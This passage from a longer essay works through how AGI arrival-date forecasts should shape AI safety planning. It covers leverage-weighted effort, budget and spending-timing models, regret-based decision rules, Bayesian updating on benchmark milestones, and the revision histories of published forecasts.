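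The estimates also depend on a moral view, because they measure the chance of a nearly ideal long-run future, a standard few people use. Someone who mainly wants people alive today to survive could value averting a takeover in 2027 as much as averting one in 2035, and so ignore this adjustment.

### Planning for the worlds where success is possible

Pessimists sometimes go further and plan only for worlds in which things turn out well. Ladish (2023), in *When you plan according to your AI timelines, should you put more …*, gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years. But for decisions about alignment strategy, he proposed planning around the median arrival date in worlds where alignment succeeds, which he guessed was about 30 years away. He thought that in over 80% of those worlds, people would have gained more than five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited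 AI system to help.

In a reply, Jackson Wagner objected that a planner should look for the worlds where success is about as likely as failure, just as a vote matters most in a close election. The logistic model shows the difference between the two rules.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of arrival | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Share of all successful worlds | 3% | 40% | 57% |
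| Leverage-weighted share | 11% | 78% | 11% |

Ladish's rule would put over half the weight on late arrival, where success is nearly certain without the planner, while Wagner's puts most of the weight in the middle. But if all three chances of success were ten times smaller, the leverage-weighted shares would be 3% for early arrival, 41% for middle and 56% for late, almost the same as the shares of successful worlds. So Ladish's rule approximates leverage weighting well only for someone who thinks success is unlikely at every date.

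Ladish points out another problem with his rule. Successful worlds have the extra years mostly because people worked to get them. If everyone relies on having 30 years and nobody negotiates a delay, they probably won't have 30 years. The rule therefore makes work on delaying AGI more urgent, although its long planning date could suggest the opposite. Ladish kept his ordinary forecast for personal matters, such as things he wanted to do before he died.

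Planning for worlds where success is possible becomes wishful thinking when the planner ignores how probable those worlds are. *continue working on hard alignment don't give up* discusses people who act as if alignment is easy because they think humanity is doomed if it is hard. It compares the two cases by multiplying the probability of each by the value people can achieve in it. Suppose a planner gives a 10% chance that alignment is easy. A project that helps only if alignment is easy, and would then raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, is worth 0.5 points in expectation. A project that helps only if alignment is hard, and would then add just 1 point, is worth 0.9. A planner who chooses the first project because "otherwise we're doomed" is ignoring the second project's benefit.

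With a 30% chance that alignment is easy, the first project would be worth 1.5 points and the second 0.7, so betting on the convenient assumption would be right. The planner should still describe it as a project with a 70% chance of achieving nothing. A plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, works in only one case in eight. If the plan does damage when an assumption fails, for example by speeding up AI development, the planner has to subtract that damage in the other seven cases.

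## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Leverage weights show where the next month of work would do most good, but not how to divide a whole budget. A funder whose weights favour early arrival could spend all of its budget preparing for it, or 60%, or 45%. The right share depends on how quickly returns diminish as spending on one period increases.

### From weights to a budget

Take the weights from Levin's example, which were 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% for four successive periods. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending on a period adds the same amount of good, so the last dollar there is worth the period's weight divided by the spending on it. The funder can't improve the budget once the last dollar is worth the same in every period, and that happens when the shares equal the weights. With square-root returns, the same reasoning gives shares proportional to the squared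 weights. In general, if the good done by spending x grows as x^a, with a between 0 and 1, then:

share of period i = w_i^(1/(1 − a)) / sum over all periods j of w_j^(1/(1 − a))

| Returns to spending | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| x^0.3 | 52% | 22% | 16% | 9% |
| Square root | 63% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

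*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a guessed exponent of 0.3 for yearly spending on safety research, so doubling the spending would produce 23% more progress.

A funder who picks a slightly wrong curve loses little. If returns follow a square root but the funder uses the logarithmic shares, the loss is about 2% of the achievable good. An equal four-way split loses 9%, and spending everything in the first period loses 21%.

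Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation for research fields. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the resources needed to solve it could span several orders of magnitude, so each doubling of resources has about the same chance of being enough. He notes that American drug approvals grew roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially. But he also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. AI safety is a new field, which favours the more concentrated budget, although a count of contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

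The formula also assumes that the weights describe leverage when every period receives equal funding. If a planner estimated leverage at today's unequal funding, the weights show which way to move money but not how much. Levin's multipliers came from survey answers that don't make clear which funding levels the respondents assumed, so the table illustrates the method and isn't a recommended budget.

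### Spreading and specialising

One person can't do enough work to use up the good opportunities in any period, so their returns are close to constant and they should usually focus on one period. They also have to learn a subject before they are useful, and learning four subjects takes most of a career. The community as a whole faces diminishing returns, so it should spread its effort across periods.

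These two pieces of advice conflict if everyone reasons alone, because each member sees that early arrival has the largest weight and so everyone chooses it. Members need to know which periods others are already working on. Suppose 100 people are divided 60/25/10/5 between the four periods, and the first and last periods have weights of 44 and 13, which assume equal effort in each period. With logarithmic returns, the next person's value is proportional to 44/60 in the first period and 13/5 in the last, so they would do three and a half times as much good in the last despite its small weight. Differences in skills and opportunities can easily outweigh a factor of that size, which is one reason for Delaney's advice that people with the same beliefs should specialise differently.

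In Forethought, Ord uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people would be least prepared. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks professionals already working on the AI transition hedge strongly and may even be betting that AGI will come early, though he admits he can't see their whole portfolio.

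The share of effort spent on early dates doesn't settle whether the balance is right. Levin placed only 15% of the important decisions before 2029, yet under diminishing returns the table puts 44% to 63% of the budget there. A better test is whether enough work would remain useful if AGI came late. Taylor and MacAskill note in their Forethought paper that research aimed at early arrival also builds a community that can later work on other problems, but that some work for late arrival loses value if people put it off.

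Work aimed at late arrival should also differ from work aimed at early arrival, because the circumstances of a late arrival are so hard to predict. Ord would put less effort into plans that depend on the details of today's situation, compromise less to please today's leaders, and avoid claims that would discredit the field if AGI takes a long time.

### When to spend

A funder can also invest money now and pay for work later. In his 2014 post on the timing of work, Ord asked when an hour of labour does most to reduce existential risk. Without a formal model, he suggested that specific research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it could address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would do anyway. Work that recruits people, builds skills or corrects the field's direction could be worth ten times more if done early. He concluded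 that effort in the following decade should favour this second kind of work.

That advice depended on a long wait. Surveys at the time gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might yield a hundred hours later. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one hour of recruiting takes 25 years to yield a hundred. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 12 years away, and in that time an hour yields nine. The decade he reserved mainly for building the field has also passed.

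Ord added a note to the post accepting a counterargument from a colleague. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares the value of a little extra work on two safety problems: one for AI that arrives within 20 years, and one for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. The early problem will receive less work in total, so with logarithmic returns a little extra is worth more there. His first model is:

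value of early work / value of later work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later resources / early resources)

Relevance measures how well people can now see what would help. The median estimates from researchers at his institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3, which favours early work. His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in all the work ever done on a problem remains a 1% increase as the field grows. Only the probabilities and the amounts of past work then matter, and the medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours later work.

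Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions, and he trusted neither number. The five estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and that range alone would move the first result from 0.5 to 10. He concluded more cautiously that neither problem is orders of magnitude better to work on than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one can be better than a typical one in the other.

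The estimates are also out of date. In 2015 the researchers thought early arrival was about a fifth as likely as later arrival. If the other medians are unchanged, even the second model favours early work once early arrival is more than a third as likely as later arrival. Many current forecasts exceed that ratio for the early period, which ends in 2035.

Cook and Corlouer turned the question into a spending schedule. Their funder chooses how much to spend each year on safety research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The aim is to maximise:

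U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. Q rises along an S-shaped curve as research and influence accumulate. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The table gives the best average yearly spending for 2022–2030 as a share of the funder's capital.

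| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

There are two ranges because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places. The bottom row changes most because, as in the earlier logistic model, a little extra effort achieves little when success is unlikely. With decades available, it is better to save until spending can reach the steep part of the curve, but there is no time to do that if AGI is probably eight years away.

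Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% of its capital a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the objective by 39% in the middle row with a median AGI arrival date of 2030, and by 12% with a median of 2050. The gain was smallest, under 2%, in the bottom row with a 2050 median, where AGI is probably far off and success is unlikely.

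The inputs are much weaker than the mathematics. The model has around 40 of them, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". He assumed that the community's money was growing at 20% a year, based on a total of $32.3 billion. That total included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after publication. Without his money, past growth would have been about 6–7% a year. In the paper's tests, slower growth lowers the best spending rate but leaves it above what the community was spending.

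Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for simple schedules that did well overall. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. These figures still support spending more than 3%, but give little support for spending 35%.

The model also treats AGI's arrival date as fixed whatever the funder does, and it ignores research by outsiders, which the authors consider its biggest weakness for late arrival. In a second version, the funder spends the community's whole capacity, including people and trust, and spending peaks after the most likely arrival year. A reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether this result was absurd enough to discredit the model. It isn't necessarily, because most of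 the probability in a skewed distribution lies after the most likely year, and waiting helps while capacity grows faster than the yearly chance of arrival falls.

A different objective can also change the schedule. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the funder tries to produce the most welfare with the money left after AGI arrives safely. Saved money is therefore still useful when it is too late to spend it on research, whereas Cook and Corlouer give it no value after AGI.

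### When no single distribution seems trustworthy

All these calculations depend on arrival probabilities, and some planners don't trust any single set of them. The next table compares three invented plans using Ord's probabilities. A plan's regret for a given date is how far it falls short of the best plan for that date.

| Plan | Within 5 years (20%) | 5–12 years (30%) | Later (50%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
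|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Slow institution-building | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Some of each | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5.9 | 3 |

A planner who maximises expected value builds institutions. One who follows minimax regret, choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, divides effort between building institutions and preparing for early arrival. Compared with only building institutions, this lowers expected value by 0.8 points but gains 5 points if AGI comes within five years.

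Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so the planner would make the same choice even if early arrival had a 1% chance. Adding a plan that the planner rejects can also change the choice. Suppose a new plan scores 14 if AGI arrives in 5–12 years and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is only 4.2 and its largest regret is 10, so neither method selects it. But it raises the best score in the middle column, which changes the largest regrets of the original plans to 10, 8 and 9, and the planner switches to building institutions.

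Minimax regret is still fairer than the ordinary feeling of regret that Ord warned against. Cotton-Barratt observes that people hate looking silly, and that years spent preparing for an early arrival that never came will look like a waste. Someone moved by that feeling counts regret only when AGI is late, while minimax regret also counts the failure to prepare when it is early.

A less drastic method is to accept a range of probabilities. Suppose the planner thinks the chance of arrival within five years is anywhere from Ord's 20% to 50%, and the relative odds of the other two periods stay the same. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median of 2030 implied at least a 50% chance of expert-level AI within five years. One cautious rule is to find each plan's lowest expected value within the range and choose the plan whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are 4.2 for emergency measures, 4.9 for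 institutions and 5.9 for some of each, so the planner does some of each. The weakness of this rule is that the most extreme forecast can determine the choice, and someone has to decide whose forecasts to include.

Robust decision making, which analysts at the research institute RAND developed for problems such as long-term water supply, starts with the plans. The analyst tests each one under many combinations of assumptions, looks for the conditions in which it does badly, and then tries to improve it. In this table, institution-building has the highest expected value when the chance of arrival within five years is below 31%. A mix of institution-building and emergency measures is best between 31% and 49%, and emergency measures alone are best above 49%. The planner therefore needs to judge only which of the three ranges the chance falls in, not its exact value. If they are confident it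 is near 20%, they have little reason to choose the cautious plan.

*Enough about AI timelines* suggests that if new forecasts keep changing someone's actions, their project may not be robust enough. This warning is reasonable for projects that are hard to redirect, but less convincing for a fund that can move money easily, since the purpose of forecasting there is to change the allocation when good evidence arrives.

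### Actions that help whenever AGI comes

The simplest way to avoid the dispute about dates is to choose actions that would help regardless of when AGI arrives. In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the ones he had been advocating: enabling outside organisations to test AI systems, improving government monitoring of AI's economic effects, investing in chips and electricity, and strengthening security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions because they would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

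An action that helps at every date can still be the wrong choice, because it may use money that would have helped more elsewhere. All three plans in the last table do some good at every date, so all three would pass Clark's test, yet their largest regrets range from 3 to 8. Some items on his list are also more open to dispute than he suggests. More chips and electricity could make AGI arrive sooner, and anyone who wants time to finish safety research might well regret that.

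Clark's own worry was that the list would be too weak. He had begun to think that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and asked whether his actions would then be sufficient. His answer was "almost certainly not". He considered three stronger measures, each of which he would probably regret if AGI came late:

- Extreme security could protect AI companies from hackers and insiders, but would make work there miserable and slow progress. Companies might later abandon it and end up less careful.
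- Mandatory testing by outsiders before release would add friction to development. The fight over California's SB 1047 gave him a preview of the political reaction.
- Dramatic public demonstrations of misuse could persuade policymakers to act. If the harm didn't follow, people might ignore later warnings, and a demonstration could also give someone the idea.

Clark offered no rule for choosing among them. Expected value supplies a simple one. If a measure does net good b when AGI is early and net harm c when it is late, it is worth taking when:

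P(early) > c / (b + c)

If mandatory testing would do five times as much good if AGI arrives early as harm if it arrives late, it is worth requiring when the chance of early arrival is above 1/6, or about 17%. Ord's estimate of a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years would narrowly justify testing, even though the planner would probably regret it. A planner who only takes actions they are sure not to regret will therefore reject some that are worth taking. If the ratio of good to harm were three to one, the threshold would be 25%, and Ord's estimate would not justify testing.

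The planner can also try to reduce c. A legislature could limit mandatory testing to the few most capable models, or write the law to expire unless renewed. Preparation helps too, since the verification technology that Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend would cost little if AGI came late.

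## Updating the distribution as time passes and evidence arrives

A legislature that puts an expiry date on a testing law will have to reconsider its probabilities for AGI's arrival date when the law expires. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that fact alone changes the probabilities.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution put a 28% chance on AGI arriving during the presidential term that ends in January 2029. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, a planner who held that distribution drops the 28% and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 72% so that they sum to one.

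| | Current term | Next term | The one after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| January 2029, still no AGI | 0% | 49% | 18% | 33% |

This is Bayes' rule with very simple evidence. Reaching the end of the current term without AGI is impossible if AGI was due in that term and certain if it was due later, so the relative odds of the later periods stay the same.

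An uneventful term would be weak evidence about which forecaster to trust. Kokotajlo gave such a term a 72% chance. If a rival gave it 95%, a planner who had trusted the two equally should then give Kokotajlo 43% of the weight and the rival 57%. The AI Futures forecast from November 2026 is easier to test. The middle of its range is a 50% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. If nobody slows progress and 2028 begins without such AI, a planner who had trusted this forecast and a rival equally should give the forecast 34% of the weight and the rival 66%, assuming the rival had again given the outcome a 95% chance.

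### Whether the remaining wait grows or shrinks

If no other evidence arrives, each year without AGI moves the median date later. The shape of the distribution determines whether the remaining wait grows or shrinks. The table gives the median remaining wait in years.

| Distribution | Now | After 5 years without AGI | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% yearly hazard | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
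| Bell curve centred 10 years away, standard deviation 3 years | 10 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| The middle forecaster from the pooling example | 12 | 12.7 | 15 |
| Davidson's calendar-year prior, from the end of 2026 | 369 | 374 | 379 |

Under a constant hazard, the planner learns nothing from a year without AGI, so the median wait stays the same. The bell curve suits someone who thinks AGI depends on finishing a known list of tasks, and under it the wait gets shorter each year. The other two distributions have long tails. On Davidson's prior, each year without AGI adds a year to the median wait, so the median date moves two years later. With more virtual successes, the wait would grow more slowly.

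Under Kokotajlo's distribution, the median wait for AGI first shrinks and then grows as years pass without it. In January 2026 the wait was about five years. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the remaining wait is a little over four years. If the next four years also pass without it, the chance of arrival in the four years after that is only 35%, so the wait has grown. A forecaster whose date always seems to be five years away may therefore be reasoning correctly, unless they also claimed to be fairly sure of the year.

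New evidence can also make a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should narrow its forecast, it replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could rise if AGI began to look further away, because the probability would spread over more years.

### Milestones passed and missed

A planner will also see what AI systems can do. For this kind of evidence, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

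new odds = old odds × P(E | AGI early) / P(E | AGI late)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive by a given date, divided by its probability if AGI won't. Suppose a planner gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, which is odds of 1 to 4. They choose a milestone for next year and think AI is 60% likely to pass it if AGI will arrive by 2031, and 30% likely if it won't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, which doubles the odds and raises the probability from 20% to 33%. A miss has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, which lowers the probability from 20% to 12.5%.

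If those likelihoods were 95% and 80%, a pass would raise the 20% only to 23%, but a miss would cut it to 6%. Even an impressive demonstration is weak evidence if nearly everyone expected it to succeed.

The planner should write down the likelihoods beforehand, because any result can look predictable afterwards. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does some of this for a company's forecast. The post predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly false by mid-2027. It does predict that, by early 2027, there will be AI that might double the speed of research engineering and that usually completes tasks taking a skilled engineer a full day. The post notes that Anthropic hasn't made clear what probability it assigns to its forecast. Without that number, nobody can calculate how much a miss should count against the company.

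How far a benchmark score should move a planner's dates depends on why they expect AGI late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. For them, disappointing scores are a reason to move their dates later. But someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. That person should barely change their dates, whether scores are high or low. The author concluded that forecasters as a group needn't change their views much after overestimating the 2025 results.

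A common mistake is to multiply the ratios for several benchmarks as if they were independent. Suppose AI passes three coding tests, each with a ratio of 2. Multiplying gives 8, which would raise the planner's 20% to 67%. But a model that passes one coding test will probably pass the others, regardless of when AGI is due. If, after the first pass, each further pass is 90% likely when AGI is early and 85% likely when it is late, the combined ratio is only 2.2, and the probability rises to 36%.

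Test results can be correlated because the tests share a weakness. Many benchmarks use tasks that a computer can easily check, and AI does unusually well on those. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts time horizons on such software tasks at around twenty times those on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. At four months per doubling, that fivefold error equals about nine months of progress. Ten new records on easily checked tasks may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

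### How reliable the evidence is

METR's November report on Anthropic surprised many forecasters. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had expected little acceleration.

But surprising evidence is strong only if the measurement is sound. Suppose real acceleration on this scale is 30% likely if AGI is early and 3% likely if it is late, a ratio of 10. Observing it would raise a 20% probability of early AGI to 71%. Now suppose an investigation has a 15% chance of reporting such acceleration when there is none. The chance of a positive report is then 40.5% if AGI is early and 17.6% if it is late. The ratio falls to 2.3, and a positive report raises the probability only to 37%.

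METR has given reasons to allow for such errors, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The index METR used measures easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR regards the staff polls that suggested a twelvefold speed-up as very weak evidence. It also warns that its estimate could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

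Part of the report wasn't new either. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for one model and 1.7 for another. A planner who had taken these estimates into account should have updated less in November than one who hadn't, because METR's figure relies partly on the same data.

People tend to update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone following AI sees a great deal of weak evidence, such as model releases, demonstrations and executives' remarks. Given this finding, they probably overreact to each of these and underreact to the rare result that deserves a large update.

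### Why a planner can't expect to revise in a known direction

In the first milestone example, the planner's chance of seeing a pass is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 36%. Averaging the updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, gives 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%, which is the starting probability. The planner's probability is more likely to fall than rise, but a rise would be larger. A planner who expects next year's evidence to raise their probability to 30% on average should already be at 30%.

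Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2031, but not to that of "AGI within five years", whose deadline moves as time passes. It also doesn't hold exactly for the median arrival date.

An unbiased forecast of the arrival date should stay the same on average across all possible futures, including those in which AGI arrives. Under a constant 10% annual hazard, the mean arrival date is year ten. After one year, there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived in year one and a 90% chance that the mean has moved to year eleven, so the average is still 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10. Every forecast so far comes from a world in which AGI hasn't arrived, so we should expect forecast dates to move somewhat later even if the forecasters were unbiased. A faster move to later dates, or a steady move to earlier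 ones, needs other evidence to explain it.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was. If p is someone's probability for a yes-or-no event, then:

movement = sum of (new p − old p)² over all revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

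For a Bayesian, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to new evidence or forgetting what they knew before. If they become very confident while their beliefs hardly move, they may be ignoring evidence against their view.

The milestone example passes the test because the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Expected movement is 0.36 × (0.133)² + 0.64 × (0.075)², or 0.01. Uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and averages 0.15 after the result, a fall of 0.01.

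In the 2019 working version, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 forecasters who had predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than a Bayesian's would have, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange moved almost exactly as much as a Bayesian's beliefs would have, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

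One person's record on one question can rarely show that they aren't updating as a Bayesian would. For a Bayesian who starts at 50% on a question that eventually resolves, the expected total movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) is 0.25, but the actual movement can occasionally be far higher. Augenblick and Rabin proved that it has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.1, and they think the true 5% threshold is nearer 1.3. Too little movement on a single question can't show that someone isn't Bayesian, because they may have seen little evidence.

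Lifland's record shows the difficulty. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at just over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022. His mid-2024 median of 2035 for AGI, a slightly different event, implies a chance of about 50%. The squares of these changes add up to roughly 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A Bayesian who starts at 10% should expect a total of 0.09 by the time the question resolves. At 50%, he should expect another 0.25, which would bring Lifland's total to about 0.35. That is more than average but far below 1.64, the limit Augenblick and Rabin give for someone who starts at 10%.

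The test doesn't work on published medians. A rational forecaster's expected value can jump by any amount, because the size of a reasonable jump depends on how spread out the distribution is, and the same is true of the median. Forecasters who want others to check their consistency should therefore publish their probabilities for the same few years at every revision.

### What moved the recorded forecasts

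Without such figures, the best available check is to read the reasons forecasters gave. AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, with reasons for many of the changes.

| Revision | Change in median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | AI improved faster than he expected on two benchmarks |
| Lifland, mid-2024 | 2038 to 2035 | At least partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
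| Lifland, December 2024 | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from the project's model, and high scores on a research benchmark |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly an argument developed by Lifland and a colleague |
| Lifland, July 2025 | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| Lifland, November 2025 | 2033 to 2035 | Results from a new model |

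Lifland's median was 2035 in mid-2024 and 2035 again in November 2025, after changes totalling eight years, including a one-year change in April 2025. The project's models contributed to every change. Correcting a model is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it shows that the earlier date came partly from the model's mistakes. A planner who had reorganised their career around the 2031 date would have been reacting to some of those mistakes.

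Kokotajlo's largest recorded change, from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, is partly a change of definition. The 2050 date is estimated from his answer to a question about human-level AI, while 2030 was his date for the point of no return. Both appear in the history as AGI medians.

Forecasters also revise their forecasts without learning anything new. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's April update, one participant corrected a summary of their own views after thinking about them more carefully, and said those views weren't stable on reflection. This happens because people, unlike an ideal Bayesian, haven't worked out everything their evidence implies.

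In that April update, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributes the changes to results from new AI models, a revised set of METR tasks, a shorter doubling time and, for Kokotajlo, a lower required time horizon.

The simple time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered. Starting from an 80% horizon of four hours, Kokotajlo's old assumptions of 5.5 months per doubling and a required horizon of three years give a wait of 58 months. His new assumptions of four months and one year give a wait of 36 months. The faster doubling accounts for 13 to 16 months of the 22-month difference, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. So about a third of the shift came from a judgement about what full coding automation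 requires. Kokotajlo changed that judgement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, but the model's results had also contributed to the faster doubling time, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice.

The small move in August is harder to interpret, because the new no-slowdown condition can bring a date forward even when beliefs about AI have not changed.

November's change was much larger and came mostly from evidence. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In one method, Lifland and colleagues simulated many futures with their model and kept only those that matched the acceleration METR reported. This is Bayes' rule carried out by simulation, and it gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the futures to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because growth was slower in the futures that remained.

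The weakness is that fewer than 4% of the model's futures matched the evidence, so the updated forecast rests on a part of the model that nobody had reason to examine closely. The low figure is also evidence against the model. If a planner had placed 80% of their trust in the model and 20% in a vaguer alternative, and the alternative had given this evidence a 20% chance, the model's share should fall to 44%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

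The Metaculus forecast moved the other way for most of this period. Its date for "weakly general AI" went from April 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026, a 16-month delay over 11 months. Under a constant hazard, the passing of time alone would have delayed the date by 11 months. The other five months could reflect a long tail, disappointing evidence or a change in who took part, and we can't distinguish these from a crowd's median.

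### How earlier predictions turned out

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Predicted for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
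| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the forecasters wrote, so AI made only about a fifth of the progress they expected. Other forecasters, in a separate survey, also overestimated the score, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

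The 65% figure depends heavily on the grading method. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged over categories instead. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put reality about one month behind the scenario, though it noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

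Dividing the scenario's timetable by the actual pace of progress, expressed as a share of the predicted pace, gives a revised date. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and placed the start of rapid acceleration 21 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, so the acceleration would begin in late 2027. The project moved the start to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

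By August the project's estimate had risen to 70–90%. Some of that rise may have come from AI Futures Project dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the failed one for SWE-bench, from its scoring. The scenario's predictions for mid-2026 did worse. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority, but the forecasters saw no sign of either. They called the prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario, although it had been one of the measures lagging behind in the first grading.

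Bolder predictions for 2025 mostly failed. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. It also lists a programmer who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his company would have AGI, defined as AI that could prove theorems as well as he could.

Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. None did, but a 60% forecast should fail two times in five. If a sceptic had given the same event a 5% chance, a planner who had trusted the two equally should now give the sceptic 70% of the weight.

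## Deciding when to change the plan

A revised forecast is not in itself a reason to change plans. Changing course costs money, time and half-finished work, so a planner should switch only when:

expected gain from the new plan over the remaining time > switching cost

Both sides of this rule include only what happens from now on. A student four years into a six-year doctorate can't recover those years by leaving. Finishing takes two more years, so the student should judge the doctorate by S(2), even if S(6) was the right test at the start.

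Suppose a planner can follow a fast plan or a slow one, and p is their probability that AGI arrives early.

| Plan | AGI early | AGI late | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6p |
| Slow | 0 | 12 | 12 − 12p |

The two plans are equally good when p is 8/18, or 44%. At 35%, the slow plan is worth 7.8 and the fast plan 6.1.

If switching plans loses 2 points, someone on the slow plan should switch only when p is above 56%, and someone on the fast plan only when p is below 33%. Between those figures, both should keep their current plans, so two people with the same beliefs can be right to follow different plans.

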